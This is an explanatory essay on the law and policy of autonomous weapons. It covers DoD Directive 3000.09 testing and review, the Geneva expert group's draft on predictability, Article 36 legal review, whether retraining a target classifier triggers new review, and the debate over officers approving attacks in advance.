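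Repeatability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a weapon's use to be lawful. Gunners cannot repeat an artillery shot exactly, because wind and small variations in the propellant scatter the shells, but they know roughly how far. If nearly all shells land within 200 metres of the aiming point, a commander can choose a point well away from a village. A drone with a frozen classifier, by contrast, may behave identically every time and still attack a school bus that nobody knew it would mistake for a launcher.

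### What testing has to show

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions against adaptive opponents. The weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and be robust enough to minimise failures and their consequences.

The 2012 edition of the directive had "ensure" where the 2023 edition has "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre (2023) calls a softer requirement. The new wording is also more realistic, since no number of passed tests can ensure that a weapon will work. But the directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence and leaves officials to set minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so two reasonable officials could disagree about whether 300 missions without a failure are enough.

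Functioning as anticipated is a stricter test than meeting a specification. The reconnaissance drone followed its table exactly when it circled above its blocked runway, but nobody had anticipated that it would circle. The directive's definition of failure lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" as a possible cause, so a maker cannot excuse a failure by showing that the planner obeyed its rules. Testers must also allow for opponents who study the machine, so replaying the same scenarios is not enough.

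Another clause calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain. A short table of written rules meets this requirement fairly easily. Freezing a network's weights makes its output repeatable but no easier to explain.

The limits on time and area do more to protect civilians than determinism does. Suppose a weapon searches an area with five civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and its classifier mistakes 2 per cent of them for military ones. The expected number of mistakes is

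area × 5 × 0.02

which is 1 for ten square kilometres and 0.1 for one. If another 50 civilian vehicles enter the area every hour, each extra hour adds one more expected mistake. A weapon that cannot finish within its limits has to break off the attack or ask the operator before continuing. Fixed-rule software is good at enforcing this, because it needs only a clock and a position.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided they engage objects and not people. The exempt weapons still have to pass the tests. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases.

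### The overdue revision

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. *Armed robots are on the horizon*, a July *Washington Post* story in the Spokesman-Review, describes the rewrite as under way. No new version seems to have been announced by early December, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The doctrine predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select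 or strike targets by itself. These statements can both be true if the doctrine describes the future and the official meant current practice. But if AI initiates an attack, doing nothing no longer prevents a mistake, and the person monitoring has to notice it in time to stop it.

Congress has not settled the matter either. The annual defence authorisation act sets much of the Pentagon's policy, and negotiations over the final 2027 version were still going on in late November, according to *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026). The Senate committee's version would have the Pentagon "maximize" its use of AI and autonomous systems while keeping commanders responsible for the use of force, according to The Spokesman-Review. The committee rejected Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposals for stricter limits.

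MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a more practical provision. The House version, which passed 219 to 206 in July, would set up a programme to report and analyse AI incidents across the department. The Patriot investigators of 1991 and 2003 had too little recorded data, so the programme could help future investigations, provided the machines log what investigators need.

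### Predictability in the Geneva text

A group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) met in Geneva from 2024 to 2026 to draft elements of a possible international agreement. Its December 2025 draft, the *Rolling text*, would prohibit the use of such weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. One way to limit the effects, according to the draft, is to restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself.

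Such a rule applies to the effects of an attack, not to how the software works. An attack controlled by an opaque network might satisfy it in a stretch of sea where the only vessels are warships, while one controlled by a planner with a dozen readable rules might fail it in a city.

By July 2026 one paragraph of the draft also required the systems themselves to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to ICRC (2026), a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross. This requirement was closer to what makers promise when they call a planner deterministic, although a deterministic system can be hard to predict and impossible to explain.

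The final report dropped the requirement. The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version removed all four terms, along with references to design and development, and blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, and Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026) reports that the group did not immediately publish the document. But the Red Cross paper independently confirms that the four terms were in the July draft. The ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit is not among the deletions that Human Rights Watch lists, so it probably survived in some form.

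The adopted text is not binding. According to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines, and the United States wanted flexibility in how people exercise judgment.

Campaigners then hoped that a review conference in November would open treaty negotiations. Instead, the conference, which ended on 21 November, gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The Red Cross repeated its call for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story, reports that the conference decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. A binding rule on predictability is therefore unlikely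 before 2028, and if one comes, it may be vague.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol and the United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 still requires US legal reviews, including for modified weapons.

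Article 36 does not prescribe a review method or mention software. Lawyers reviewing a weapon need to know what it will do, and determinism helps them only a little. If the planner uses written rules, the lawyers can read the conditions under which it would attack. If a classifier supplies the facts, they also need its error rates for the places and weather in which the force will use it. Approving a weapon "for use against military vehicles" leaves the harder question of classification errors unresolved, because the weapon will attack whatever its classifier labels as a military vehicle.

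Because the duty covers "some or all circumstances", reviewers can approve a weapon for open water and prohibit it in towns. Such restrictions work best if the planner can check them against something it can measure, such as its position.

Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, puts into practice the ministry's five ethical principles for AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. A maker could offer determinism as partial evidence of understanding or reliability, but a system that always gives the same answer to the same input is reliable only if that answer is right. Checking this after a weapon enters service requires records of whom it harmed. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. If this criticism is right, the ministry lacks some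 of the evidence it needs to judge reliability in the field.

### Does retraining count as a change?

A review applies to the weapon that the reviewers examined. Under Directive 3000.09, any change after initial operational testing needs enough further testing to show that it has not weakened critical safety features. Each new or revised operating state needs its own tests. A change to the "state transition matrix", which describes how the system can move from one state to another, may require testers to retest the whole system.

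Those last two clauses suit a planner built as a state machine. Suppose a weapon can be searching, tracking or asking for permission. Retraining its classifier adds no states or transitions, but it changes which vehicles trigger the existing transitions. An official who checked only for new states would find nothing to test, even though the clause on "any further changes" covers the update.

The directive also requires continued monitoring after a weapon enters service, in case a new operating environment calls for new tests. The Patriot battery at Dhahran shows why. Running it for days instead of hours made the old test results useless, even though the code had not changed.

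At the same time, the directive requires tests showing that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI on new data. This makes sense because a force needs to correct mistakes quickly in a war, but each correction is another change to test. Automated tests, which the directive recommends wherever feasible, are probably the only way to make corrections quickly and still test each one.

A memorandum of autumn 2026 on weapons against drones gives more weight to speed. According to the Pentagon's announcement, printed in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, once a system has passed a weapons safety review, the armed services will not review it again in the same configuration and for the same use "unless a material change creates a new risk". Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk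 and give written reasons if they refuse a request. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the defense secretary later issued a corrected copy, so the wording may have changed.

Much of this is sensible. A base without a defence against drones is also in danger, and repeating a review of identical software for an identical use adds no new information. But the safety review matters more here than for other weapons because many counter-drone systems are exempt from the directive's senior review, some because they defend bases under supervision and others because they jam drones without shooting at them.

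The announcement does not define "material change" or mention retraining. A maker could argue that new weights are only data, like an updated map, and so do not change the configuration. But new weights can change which objects the weapon attacks, which a reviewer would want to know. The phrase "creates a new risk" is also a problem, because people often cannot tell whether retraining has created a risk until they test for it. The military detectors that improved on aerial pictures after retraining became worse on pictures from the ground, and only testing them on ground pictures revealed this. Officials who wait for evidence of a new risk before ordering a review may never get that evidence.

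The rules set different thresholds for a new test or review:

| Rule | What triggers it | Does retraining a target classifier count? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, testing | Any change after initial operational testing | Yes, though officials decide how much testing is appropriate |
| Directive 3000.09, senior review | Algorithms that differ substantially and fall outside the earlier approval | It depends on the size of the change and the wording of the approval |
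| Geneva draft of December 2025 | A modification with a significant impact on identifying, selecting or engaging targets, or on expected effects | Yes, if the impact is significant |
| Counter-drone memorandum | A material change that creates a new risk | Undefined |
| Article 36 | A new weapon | Open to argument |

The safest reading treats retraining as a material change until tests show otherwise. This need not cause long delays, because automated checks against stored test images could settle many cases in hours. A change to written rules sometimes deserves lighter treatment, because engineers may be able to prove that it affects only one option. They can rarely prove that about retraining, which may alter every weight.

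Officials also need to compare each version with the one they approved, rather than with the previous week's version. Suppose weekly retraining raises the false-positive rate by 0.1 percentage points each time. No single update looks material, but after 20 weeks the rate has risen from 2 to 4 per cent. On the road with 990 civilian vehicles, false alarms have gone from about 20 to about 40. The directive's rule on senior review correctly uses the previously approved weapon as the baseline for judging a modified one.

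### Planner code written by AI

An AI tool may have written the planner's fixed code, so retraining is not the only way a machine can alter a weapon's behaviour. This doesn't make the code less deterministic, but when a maker says that people wrote the rules, a buyer may reasonably ask which people wrote them.

The Pentagon's software instruction, dated 31 August (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*), treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires human approval where safety is at stake. MeriTalk adds that developers remain fully accountable for such code and must check it for logical errors and subtle bugs before adding it to a program. They must also review AI-generated tests, which may contain the same mistake as the code. If one model wrote both the delivery drone's rule for turning home and the tests for that rule, both might leave out wind,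 and the drone would still pass the tests.

Teams also have to record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. If one version of a coding tool is later found to mishandle units of distance, engineers can use the record to find everything that version generated. The instruction covers code, scripts and automated tests. It may not cover a patrol plan that a language model drafted and officers stored in a library, even though the plan determines what the machine does just as code does.

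### Approving an attack in advance

An officer who approves a library of attacks for stated conditions may be miles away, or asleep, when the planner selects one. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks an officer can exercise in advance the judgment that the law of war requires. He told the *Washington Post* that the US military would use more advanced autonomous weapons where commanders had already decided to use force and obtained legal approval. *The Spokesman-Review* quotes him as saying that, according to Pentagon policy, "the last point of human responsibility changes, but human responsibility never goes away".

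This side's best argument rests on the wording of the law. The rule of proportionality compares the civilian harm a commander expects with the military advantage the commander anticipates, based on what was reasonable to believe at the time of the decision. Armed forces already launch missiles that fly for an hour, and nobody requires the commander to see the target at impact. Officers who plan ahead can also consult lawyers and maps, whereas the captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes to decide and the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one. In the Geneva talks, a US official argued that human judgment in armed conflict is "often flawed, even when legally compliant".

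The opposing argument also rests on the text. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those in charge to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. An officer who has stopped monitoring the attack cannot notice either problem. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) makes the related point that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where.

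Facts can also go out of date quickly. Suppose an officer sees that a yard is free of civilians, and the chance that one enters in any given minute is 2 per cent. The chance that somebody has entered is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 per cent after ten minutes

1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70 per cent after an hour

The approval could require that no civilian be present, but the planner would need a classifier to check this. The missile that flies for an hour has the same problem, so it is a better precedent for attacks on bridges than for attacks on yards.

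Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that software cannot supply the judgment that close ground combat requires. A child crouched by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behaviour to decide which. Ramos led a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He uses this to argue for keeping humans in charge, but it is also evidence that a human on the spot, with good information and strong reasons to be careful, can make the same kind of mistake as a machine. His stronger point is that he knew at once that the decision had been his and told his commander so.

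The two sides are closer than they seem. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little they could mistake for a target. The ICRC would restrict them to targets that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, whereas a school becomes a military target only if soldiers use it, and it stops being one when they leave. An officer can therefore approve an attack on a tank well in advance with much more confidence than an attack on a school, though someone still has to consider who is near the tank.

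Determinism helps Horowitz's side because an officer who approves several options without knowing which facts will lead to which option has approved very little. If the planner always makes the same choice from the same facts, the officer can examine those choices beforehand, and investigators can later work out whether the approval was wrong or the planner received false information. But the weapon remains autonomous. Under the Geneva draft of December 2025, a system can count as a lethal autonomous weapon even if a person set its target parameters.

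Ramos's side argues that determinism resolves none of the objections and makes one of them worse. The law forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering. A planner whose table does not include surrender signals, such as a white cloth, will carry out an approved attack on them every time, whereas a soldier might disobey the plan. Officers can reduce this danger by letting each approval expire after a few minutes, so that somebody has to review the situation again. However, a shorter period also means that less of the decision is made in advance.
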